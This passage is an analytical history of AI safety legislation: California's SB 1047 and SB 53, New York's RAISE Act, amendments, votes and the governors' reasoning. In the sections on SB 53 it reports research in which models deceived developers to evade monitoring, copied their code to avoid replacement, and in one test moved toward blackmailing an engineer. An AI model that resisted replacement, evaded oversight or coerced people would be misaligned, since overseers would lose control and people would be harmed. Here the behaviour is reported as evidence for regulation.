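The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on 15 August with a long list of changes that Wiener had proposed. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them for the Center's advocacy arm. These were the main concessions:

| Provision | Before | After | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety | The state could punish a company when nothing had gone wrong |
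| Certification | Sworn under penalty of perjury | A statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability | Developers could go to jail |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a board of nine | Too much bureaucracy |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", a familiar legal test | Nobody can foresee everything a model might do |
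| Modified models | A threshold that the state could change | No duties for anyone who spends under $10 million on modification | The bill would burden open-source developers |
| Misuse by others | Harm that a model "enabled" | Harm that it "materially enabled" | Developers would pay for harm that criminals could have done anyway |
| Safety tests | Specified before training | Recorded before release | Developers cannot design every test in advance |
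| Court orders | The bill named shutdown and deletion as remedies | Ordinary rules for injunctions | The attorney general's powers were too broad |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists for models and cloud computing | No such duty | Start-ups and large companies feared side effects |

The perjury change is a good example of how Wiener bargained. He had been right in July that an honest mistake could not be perjury, but he gave up the clause anyway, which weakened the bill little and removed his opponents' most frightening claim. The change to price lists was a bigger loss for one of his allies, Economic Security Project Action, which had wanted them for the sake of small firms. Because that provision had nothing to do with catastrophe, giving it up brought the bill a little closer to what critics had said it was.

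Some changes made the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with sensitive parts blacked out, instead of sending them only to the state. Auditors would have to follow binding rules and would face fines for knowingly misrepresenting what they found. The final bill also brought the first annual audits forward from 2028 to 2026.

The final version kept the ban on releasing dangerous models but changed its wording. In July the ban had applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm. The final version required an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" such harm. Under the July wording, the developer of a model that contained the information needed to make a nerve agent, but reliably refused to provide it, might have worried about the information alone. The final wording put more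 weight on whether the safeguards would hold.

Most of these concessions reduced the bill's cost to companies. None removed a type of catastrophe from the definition of critical harm, so opponents who thought those catastrophes were imaginary had no reason to change their minds.

### How opponents received the changes

Anthropic moved the furthest. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists the company's requests, which included no fines before harm, no Frontier Model Division, no mention of perjury, and no duty for cloud providers to check the identity of customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model. Wiener granted most of the first three and refused the fourth. Anthropic judged the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred. It also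 told Newsom that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents had "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late.

One supporter complained to CalMatters that losing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass.

Other critics thanked Wiener but still opposed his bill. Two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August that Wiener had made "great improvements". They liked the public reporting, the whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster. But they repeated Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected present harms, and added that it lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". They proposed stopping AI-assisted weapons by controlling the physical tools needed to make them. That would help against pathogens, which someone has to grow in a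 laboratory, but not against cyberattacks.

Wiener often defended the bill as light-touch by stressing that only a few large companies would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that this risked regulatory capture, because those few companies could dominate the regulators.

In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition of opponents accepted that the bill's supporters had made the amendments "in good faith" but objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which no amendment of this kind could fix.

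OpenAI came out against the bill six days after the amendments. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported his aim of developing frontier models safely but thought the federal government should regulate them. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise, and that a state law would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It said states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

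Wiener answered the same day. He said the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This is nearly right, because although OpenAI mentioned the safety plans, the attorney general and the new board, it objected only to a state being in charge of them. It did not argue that the testing was too expensive, the fines too high or the release ban unworkable.

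The reply was good because it left OpenAI with an argument about who should act. Anthropic gave Newsom the better answer to that question on the same day, saying that federal rules might be best in theory but Congress was unlikely to pass any in time. OpenAI's letter also gave Wiener an argument he seems not to have used, which is that a company that wants federal security agencies to handle AI-assisted weapons can hardly think them science fiction.

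OpenAI's opposition further weakened the charge of regulatory capture. Astral Codex Ten enjoyed this, but doubted that any opponent had admitted a mistake or stopped making the charge.

### The votes

Wiener's later campaign platform gives the Senate's vote on SB 1047 as 32 to 1. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that this was the first Senate vote, on 21 May. The Assembly had not yet amended the bill, and neither OpenAI nor anyone in Congress had publicly opposed it.

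The Assembly voted on 28 August. Fortune (2024) reported an early count of 41 to 9, but members can add their votes after the roll call if the result stays the same. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, gave 48 to 16. Both later counts total 64, so one member probably changed sides.

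Because the Assembly had amended the bill, it went back to the Senate for a final vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced that the Senate had approved it by 29 to 9, while Bustamante gives the vote as 30 to 9. Nine senators opposed the bill by either count, up from one in May, even though Wiener had made it milder in the meantime. His concessions may have prevented worse losses, but they did not win back the support the bill lost during the summer's campaign against it.

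### The governor's reasons

Newsom discussed the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. He worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry and told the audience, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he thought some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical". The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that he also spoke of a "deep sense of responsibility" to address "more extreme concerns" that he thought many people shared, including AI's biggest promoters.

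Newsom came closest to the doomer charge when he distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones, and he kept to that distinction in his veto message twelve days later. He wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He contrasted the bill with more than a dozen he had signed on "specific, known risks". Ng and Lofgren had made much the same complaint, Ng in ruder terms.

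Yet Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. He replied "I disagree" to people who saw "no problem here to solve", including those who called the danger science fiction, and to people who said California had no role in national security, including OpenAI. He also called the bill "well-intentioned".

Most of the message concerns the bill's design. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

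His point about size has some merit. The bill's $100 million threshold was fixed, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had told worried start-ups in June that only a new law could change it. The bill would not have covered a cheap model trained specifically to design pathogens. But Wiener had made the bill narrow because opponents feared for small developers, and he had spent the summer citing its narrow scope as proof that it was light-touch. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone wanted the bill vetoed because it exempted small models.

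The argument for regulating AI by its use is weaker. The same general model can draft a shopping list for one customer and help another make a nerve agent, so a developer cannot easily limit testing to dangerous uses. Astral Codex Ten imagined al-Qaeda adapting a published model for terrorism and asked whether the group would comply with California's rules on high-risk uses. Such rules make sense for a hospital or a bank, which a regulator can find and fine.

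Newsom's demand for evidence is hard to reconcile with his statement that the state should act before a major catastrophe. Evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened has to be about trends. Anthropic had described such a trend to him in August, but Wiener had relied mostly on expert opinion. Newsom could reasonably have wanted better evidence, but he did not explain how much would be enough.

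Light-touch language, endorsements and Wiener's denial that the bill was about extinction were enough to get it through both houses of the legislature, but the governor vetoed it even though he agreed that the danger was real. His veto message doesn't show whether a different answer to the "doomer" charge would have persuaded him, especially if the bill's supporters were right that he was protecting wealthy allies.

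### Wiener's statement after the veto

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He wished that Newsom's staff had raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the text. He called the suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd", because "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had helped to craft it. Wiener was again answering criticism by citing the bill's expert supporters, which did not meet the objection, since Newsom had asked for an analysis of where the technology was heading.

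He was more persuasive about the companies' voluntary commitments. In August he had cited them as proof that the bill asked for little. Now he argued that they "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", which is a reason to have a law. He also described the stakes in stronger terms, calling the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" whose decisions affect "the future of the planet", though he still did not mention extinction.

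Newsom had announced a group of experts to advise on AI rules, and Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead it. Wiener said he looked forward to working with the group when the legislature returned the next year.

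## 2025 in California: a transparency bill becomes law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three people to advise him on how California should regulate the most capable AI models. They were Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Wiener built his second bill around their report and said the bill followed the advice of the governor's own experts.

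### The governor's experts

The panel published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. It recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies would publish how they test their models and manage the risks, and others would have ways to check. Independent researchers could evaluate the models, employees could report dangers without fear of punishment, and companies would tell the state about serious incidents. The panel did not endorse any particular bill.

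Newsom had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, but his experts accepted evidence beyond harm AI had already caused. They included modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the history of other industries, such as tobacco, whose companies hid what they knew about lung cancer. They wrote that AI without safeguards could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", though experts disagreed about how likely these were.

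In 2024, people who cited Hinton and Bengio in support of SB 1047 could expect opponents to reply that Li and Ng disagreed. That reply did not work against the 2025 report, because Li had led it and Bengio had reviewed a draft.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, well before the report was ready. It first contained only the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version in May by 37 votes to 0, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Wiener added the duties on AI companies in July, once he had the panel's recommendations. Encode AI (2025), a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, announced the change with the panel's phrase, "trust-but-verify". Wiener stressed that he had left out liability, ending one social media message with the words "No liability",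 according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

His office's statement to the Senate began with the governor's veto and the governor's panel, then described the bill. This was a version of the endorsement answer, in which the endorsement came from the man who had to sign the bill. It was also a good reply to the charge that effective altruists had written the law, since Newsom had chosen the panel.

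The Secure AI Project joined Encode AI and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor of the 2025 bill. The Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction had appeared in the 2024 hearing papers, was no longer a sponsor, and legislative staff did not list it as a supporter. They did list the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory, along with an ironworkers' union and Mothers Against Media Addiction, so critics could still call some of the supporters doomers.

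### How the two bills differ

The table compares the final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
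| Testing | Developers must test for critical harm before release and keep detailed records | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, with summaries of the results |
| Precautions | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Large developers must follow their own published framework |
| Liability | The attorney general may seek damages as well as fines | No new liability for harm |
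| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down before they start training it | No duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No duty, but large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
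| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

If a company's tests showed that its new model gave useful help with making a nerve agent, SB 1047 would have barred the company from releasing it while an unreasonable risk of mass casualties remained. Under SB 53, whether the company may release the model depends on its own framework. Releasing the model breaks the law if the framework rules that out. If the framework allows release with some monitoring, the company may do so as long as it publishes a summary of its findings. It may black out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

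Wiener made the law sound slightly weaker than it is when he appeared in October on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that a company could simply declare that it had no safety policy, and that he relied on embarrassment to prevent this. But the enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and sets a fine for failing to publish one. A company could still write a framework that promised very little.

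He also made the law sound stricter on smaller companies than it is, telling legislators that such companies would disclose "basic high level safety details". The statute requires a frontier developer with revenue under $500 million to disclose its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, none of which is a safety test. Smaller developers must also report critical incidents, but the clause on fines applies only to large developers.

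SB 53's fines are low for the companies that pay them. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model whose computing power cost $1 billion. But the final SB 1047 allowed such fines only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 lets the state fine a company for a missing document even if nobody has been hurt. Trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

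### Loss of control in the law and in Wiener's speeches

SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047 but more explicit about AI systems that escape human control. Its catastrophic risks include a model escaping its developer's control, which was not among SB 1047's critical harms. Several of SB 53's duties also reflect this concern.

SB 53 makes companies describe and report the danger of a model escaping control, whereas SB 1047 would have made them prepare to switch such a model off. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring, if this clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. A large developer's framework must cover models that it uses only internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments.

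In its statement to the Senate, Senator Scott Wiener's office quoted the governor's panel on "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". In a September press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office promoted the bill as having the world's first requirement to report dangerous deception by AI systems. It gave the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work.

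In his spoken remarks, Wiener mostly talked about weapons and cyberattacks. The Assembly's privacy committee held a final hearing on the bill on 11 September, and its vice-chair, the Republican Diane Dixon, asked him what the worst scenario was and what could "destroy the human race". According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), he named nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, attacks on the banks or the electricity grid, and cybercrime on a huge scale. He also mentioned chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves, but admitted that the bill might not cover this. He did not mention loss of control, which the bill covered.

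He was answering unprepared and may simply have chosen the easiest examples, but he had done the same on Lawfare's podcast in 2024. Dixon had given him a clear opportunity to say that some of the bill's supporters worried about AI that no longer obeys anyone, and that some of its clauses addressed that risk. He treated the question about the human race as one about criminals and accidents, and she told him his examples were great.

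In 2024, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis of SB 1047 with a warning of human extinction. The committee's analysis *SB 53* (2025) opened instead with the veto and the governor's panel. But fourteen pages in, it quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and explained that loss of control was one of the signatories' concerns.

The staff also cited experiments, which Wiener's 2024 letters had not. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students used chatbots to identify four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and get instructions for making them, all within an hour. In 2022 researchers set a drug-design system to look for toxic molecules, and in six hours it proposed 40,000 potential chemical weapons. In another experiment, a model due for replacement copied its code to the computer meant for its successor. Anthropic's researchers told a version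 of Claude that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and the model moved towards blackmailing him.

Each result has limits. Making a pathogen takes much more than having the instructions. The drug-design system was a small, specialised model that neither of Wiener's bills would have covered. The blackmail happened in a scenario researchers had invented, and a company would probably not have to report a similar result under SB 53, because the law exempts deception in tests designed to elicit it. Even so, the staff's evidence is better than a list of famous people who are worried, and Wiener could have used it to answer Dixon.

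### The September amendments

On 5 September, a week before the final votes, Wiener heavily amended the bill. He told the hearing that he had worked with interested groups and with Newsom's administration, and Adam Billen of Encode AI also said the changes came from negotiations with both.

The bill's largest loss was the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The privacy committee had added it in July over the technology industry's objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers, and the Department of Technology will instead make recommendations to the legislature every year. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models used only internally, and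 could send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Developers also no longer had to report the theft of a model unless it led to death or injury. This is strange for a law meant to give early warning, because a thief could spend months removing a frontier model's safeguards and its developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state until somebody got hurt. In 2024 the former defence official Andrew Weber had praised SB 1047 for protecting against this kind of theft.

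The staff pointed out that the audits had matched the panel's emphasis on independent evaluation. Without the audits, SB 53 reflects the panel's "trust" more than its "verify". The state can still fine a large company for false statements about its risks, and employees can report what they see, but no outsider has a right to inspect the company.

### Supporters and opponents

Anthropic endorsed the bill three days later. Anthropic (2025) welcomed that it relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their own safety programmes. The endorsement was much warmer than the company's letter about SB 1047.

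Anthropic also thought developers should give more detail about their tests than Wiener's amended bill required, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The amendments had just removed the attorney general's power to make some of those updates. Among Anthropic's rivals, SB 53 most burdens giants such as Google and Meta, which can easily afford the paperwork, and this counts against seeing Anthropic's position as regulatory capture.

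Wiener's press release quoted start-up founders alongside academics. Steve Newman, who had co-founded the company whose product became Google Docs, called the bill "reasonable and well-informed". Stuart Russell, who had also supported SB 1047, said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops, and that leading companies agreed AI could cause catastrophes in the near future.

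The other large AI companies said little at the hearing. When Dixon asked why the big platforms had not taken a position, Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. Trade groups made the industry's case. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, but their representatives spoke briefly, and the Chamber and TechNet thanked him for his work.

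In their joint letter, they acknowledged the danger but complained that a law aimed at large companies ignored "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". They cited DeepSeek, a fairly small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. The governor's panel had used the same example to warn against thresholds based on a developer's size. Wiener told Dixon that start-ups lacked the resources of Google or OpenAI and that he had to strike a balance. That is a fair reason for sparing them audits and long reports, but a weaker one for asking them nothing about safety.

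Wiener twice told the committee that SB 53 was a "light touch" bill. He also argued that a serious accident would provoke a much harsher law, so companies that cared about innovation should want some precautions now. This argument depends on a serious accident being possible, but not on AI threatening human extinction, and it appeals to people who mainly want to protect the industry's growth.

The committee approved the bill 12 to 1. The Assembly passed it the next day with an early count of 45 to 7, and members who added their votes later brought the total in favour to 59. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists Dixon among them. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

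Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), described the law as a way to "enhance online safety" and did not use the word "catastrophic", although the law is mainly about managing catastrophic risk. In the announcement, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said the law moved California towards their principles, and Wiener spoke of "commonsense guardrails" and of trust, fairness and accountability.

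### The whistleblowers

Whistleblower protection was one of the two safest parts of the bill in January, but by the end of the year it was the most criticised. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* showed that the September amendments had removed contractors, board members and most employees from the law's protection, leaving only those employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

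This criticism is right, and it matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to test their models for dangerous abilities. The committee's staff noted that the bill would not protect these testers. The law also does not cover an engineer who works on a model's speed and happens to notice that it has disabled its own monitoring, unless her job includes safety. California's general whistleblower law may still protect her if she reports a violation of SB 53.

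The Public Press also reported that the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, unless they accurately predict a catastrophe. It seems to have misread the text. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. The employee doesn't need proof, and no harm needs to have occurred. The law's list of incidents, most of which involve death or injury, helps define which employees are covered but doesn't limit what they may report.

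The new law's threshold for protecting whistleblowers is still high. If a safety tester reports that a model could help thieves steal $100 million, the law doesn't protect her unless lives are also at risk or the company has broken a rule, because the loss is well below $1 billion. SB 1047 set a lower financial threshold, $500 million, and protected far more people.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said that companies had feared unfair accusations and leaks of trade secrets, and that the sponsors had tried to find a balance. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. He also called protecting people who report dangers that break no law a "very bold new step", but the Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways had protected such people for years.

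### Wiener's account in October

Three weeks after the signing, during a discussion of AI politics on Lawfare's podcast, Alan Rozenshtein suggested that Wiener broadly belonged to the AI safety movement. Wiener reframed the question as "effective altruist versus accelerationists" and said that most people were somewhere between the two, without accepting or rejecting Rozenshtein's description of him. He objected both to people who wanted to press ahead without worrying and to people who did not want "anything" to happen.

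In 2024 he had told interviewers that he was not a doomer. His 2025 answer was more relaxed and probably more effective, because it made the label sound like a description of a small minority rather than an accusation he had to disprove. He still avoided saying what he thought about extinction. His example of the danger the law guards against was a chemical weapon attack.

He retold the story of the San Francisco dinners and added that the engineers and founders there had worried about relying on unenforceable promises. That origin helps against the charge of science fiction, since these people knew the technology well, but it does little against a critic who thinks effective altruism is common in those circles.

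Kevin Frazier raised the related charge that Wiener had written SB 1047 in secret with one side of the debate. Wiener called this "conspiracy-brain". He said he had sent his 2023 outline to investors and technology executives he knew might dislike it, but had heard almost nothing back. He said he had then sent a draft to several people who later opposed the bill, and that some of them had thought it reasonable. He declined to name them, so nobody can check his account of their reaction.

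Wiener also thought that supporters had made his work harder. He said both sides had read their hopes and fears into SB 1047 and described a much bigger bill than the one he wrote. That is a fair complaint about people who presented it as protection against the end of the world. He was less careful about the polls. He remembered them showing nearly 80 per cent support, but the poll that both sides had worded together found 62 per cent.

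### Why Newsom signed

The Senate's final votes on the two bills were almost identical. Support in the Assembly rose from 49 votes to 59, but both bills had comfortable majorities. The governor must therefore be the main reason only one became law.

Wiener attributed the different outcome to the bills' content. He told Lawfare that SB 1047 was a liability law and "that didn't fly", whereas SB 53 is a transparency law. Newsom's veto message supports this explanation, since he had complained in it of "stringent standards" and SB 53 sets hardly any. The September amendments also support it. The privacy committee had approved the bill in July with no votes against it, when it still included audits, so Wiener did not need to remove them to satisfy that committee. He removed them after talking to the governor's administration and the industry.

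Yet SB 53 kept the feature that Newsom had criticised most prominently, the focus on the largest models. It uses the same computing-power threshold as SB 1047 and exempts developers with less revenue from most of its duties. Those duties also do not depend on how people use a model, which was another of his complaints about SB 1047. The annual review of the law's definitions only slightly addresses his objection to the focus on size. Newsom either changed his mind about size or had never cared about it as much as his veto message suggested.

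Newsom's panel is the best explanation for why he signed the bill. He had asked for an empirical analysis, and by 2025 he had one from experts he had chosen. Vetoing a bill that followed much of their advice would have been awkward. His staff also negotiated the text this time, as Wiener had wished they had in 2024, and at the signing Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". The panel's advice could not have helped SB 1047 in its original form, however. The panel recommended disclosure, whistleblower protection and incident reports, and Wiener dropped the release ban and the shutdown duty.

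Industry support explains less of SB 53's success than its milder content does. Anthropic had cautiously favoured SB 1047 too, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. The company endorsed SB 53 only after the Senate had passed an early version and the privacy committee had approved a stronger one. The quieter opposition probably mattered more. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written letters against SB 1047, and a governor who worries about a "chilling effect" on the industry would notice their absence from a hearing. But SB 53 gave them much less to oppose, so the quieter opposition was largely an effect of the milder content.

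Wiener's new wording explains the least. He called both bills light-touch and used weapons and attacks on the grid as examples for both. His new terms, such as "transparency" and "no liability", described real changes in the bill. Once the bill was law, he also described it less modestly. In February 2026 he said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), and his congressional campaign's *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026) credits him with passing "sweeping AI guardrails".

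## 2025 in New York: Bores, Gounardes and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores began drafting New York's bill in August 2024, a month before Newsom vetoed Wiener's SB 1047. Bores was a Democrat in his thirties who represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the State Assembly. He said in a spring 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, that he had gone through the public debate over SB 1047 and accepted about 95 per cent of the critiques. He sent drafts to five or six leading AI developers in the summer of 2024 and again that December, and asked them for edits.

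The 95 per cent figure is generous. Bores left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its damages for harm, but he kept the ban on releasing dangerous models, the annual audits and the focus on the largest developers, the feature Newsom had criticised most prominently. He introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in the New York State Assembly on 5 March, and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in the Senate three weeks later. As MultiState's *The RAISE Act* noted, Wiener's SB 53 did not yet include any safety reporting, so New York's bill was much more ambitious than California's until July.

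### A floor for the companies

Bores had an unusual defence against the charge of science fiction because he had worked in the industry. He has a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning, and spent nearly five years at the data company Palantir. He left over its work for US immigration enforcement, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025). He then joined a start-up that used early transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. In Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*, he admitted that its products "were not that great" and that the company had failed.

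This background made him hard to mock as someone who had seen too many films. He said he used AI every day and wanted government to use more of it, and that his worries were about the longer term. But he had worked with much weaker systems, and that experience is not evidence that a chatbot can help make a pathogen. He told the podcast that he did not claim to be the foremost safety researcher, and that the bill left many judgements to people who do that work every day.

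His main argument was that the bill set a minimum standard. Developers would write a safety plan, pay an outsider to check that they followed it, report serious incidents, and not punish employees who gave warnings. He said the companies had already promised most of this to the Biden administration. He worried that a company two months behind its rivals might decide to skip a test. He compared such a company to cigarette makers who knew their products caused cancer and denied it, and to oil companies that hid what they knew about climate change.

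The comparison with tobacco fits a bill about disclosure, since tobacco companies did their harm partly by concealing research, but it fits AI less well because smokers were already dying when the companies lied. Bores conceded that, as far as he could tell, no current AI product came near the bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Wiener had conceded something similar in May 2024.

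Bores and Wiener both called their bills light-touch, but Wiener had pointed to the stronger measures he rejected as proof of his restraint. Bores said of his bill, "I don't think this is the furthest that we should go." He was also working on a separate bill to make AI companies strictly liable for anything that went wrong, one of the measures Wiener had rejected. An opponent who feared that a modest law would lead to harsher ones could have quoted Bores.

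Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, liked the bill but questioned Bores about its weak points. He said the ban on releasing dangerous models would fall hardest on companies such as Meta that publish their models' weights, since they cannot monitor how people use a model or withdraw it after release. Bores replied that the bill was neutral between open and closed models. He asked whether there was any capability, such as making powerful bioweapons, that nobody should publish, and argued that anyone who said yes had accepted that the risks of publishing need weighing. He added that the legislature could change the law if it started to shut down open-source work.

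That is a better answer than Wiener's in 2024 because it acknowledges the cost. It did not satisfy the AI Alliance (2025), a group of open-source developers and academics. The group wrote to legislative leaders in June that the bill would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI innovation.

Labenz also asked whether Bores would settle for a law that only required companies to publish a plan. Bores said the bill was already the compromise. He called third-party audits "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core". The legislature passed the bill in June without either.

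Bores has not publicly explained in any detail why his bill lost its audit requirement. He told Tech Brew that companies had sent more suggested changes after March and that he had amended the bill in May and again in June. Unlike Wiener, who gave up his audits after talks with the California governor's staff, Bores lost his before New York's governor became involved.

Bores could also make his bill sound milder than it was. His opinion article that autumn, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, described the ban as covering models that the developers' "own tests" found too dangerous. The bill's text had no such limit, so a developer that tested carelessly, found nothing and released a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties would still have broken the law.

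The article's best argument was about competition. If one company spends six months testing a model and its rival spends three, the rival launches first and takes customers, so the careful company cuts its next test to three months. New York had faced a similar problem in data security. It set rules for financial firms in 2017 and for any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and Wall Street stayed. Readers who doubt that AI will ever kill anyone may still be unconvinced, since data breaches already happen every week. But the precedent does rebut the claim that a state cannot demand "reasonable" precautions from technology companies without driving them away.

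### Gounardes and the warnings from the industry

Gounardes had already fought technology companies over a law he passed to protect children online. He talked about AI as he might have about any product. When the Senate passed the bill on 12 June, he asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). He called the bill a "reasonable, commonsense safeguard" of the kind people expect from any company with a potentially dangerous product.

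The comparison to car safety distances Gounardes from the "doomer" label, though he never denied being one. People can want brakes on a car without holding any view on superintelligence. But regulators knew how many people died in cars without seatbelts, and nobody has comparable figures for frontier models, which weakens the comparison.

The sponsors used AI companies' own warnings to support the bill. Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned that AI's ability to help create biological threats was becoming "quite significant", and complained that the world was not taking his company seriously. On 31 July, the sponsors issued a joint statement, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (New York State Senate, 2025), and declared in its headline that Altman was right and that New York must pass the RAISE Act. They added that they did not need to spin the bill, because AI leaders were "making the case for us".

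Altman's warning is good evidence that the danger isn't a fantasy of people outside the industry, and Wiener had used OpenAI's statements in the same way. A reader of the headline could easily have thought that Altman wanted the RAISE Act, but he had not endorsed it, and in 2024 OpenAI had argued that such risks were a matter for the federal government.

Three weeks later the sponsors pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's new code of practice for AI. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025), they wrote that the claim such companies could not follow safety rules "was always a lie". The signatures show that large developers can accept rules of this general kind, but a second, slightly different set could still add costs, and that objection eventually carried the most weight with Hochul.

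The sponsors also took a harsher tone than Wiener had. His angriest letter in 2024 corrected what two investors had said about the text of his bill. The July statement accused "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of paying for a "disinformation campaign". In October, Gounardes said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that he couldn't tell whether opponents were wilfully ignorant or "more nefarious", but that the consequences were the same. Bores said that groups which had lost the argument wanted to "carpet bomb the legislative process with money". He was referring to Californian venture capital firms that, by his account, declined to comment on his drafts and then spent heavily against the bill.

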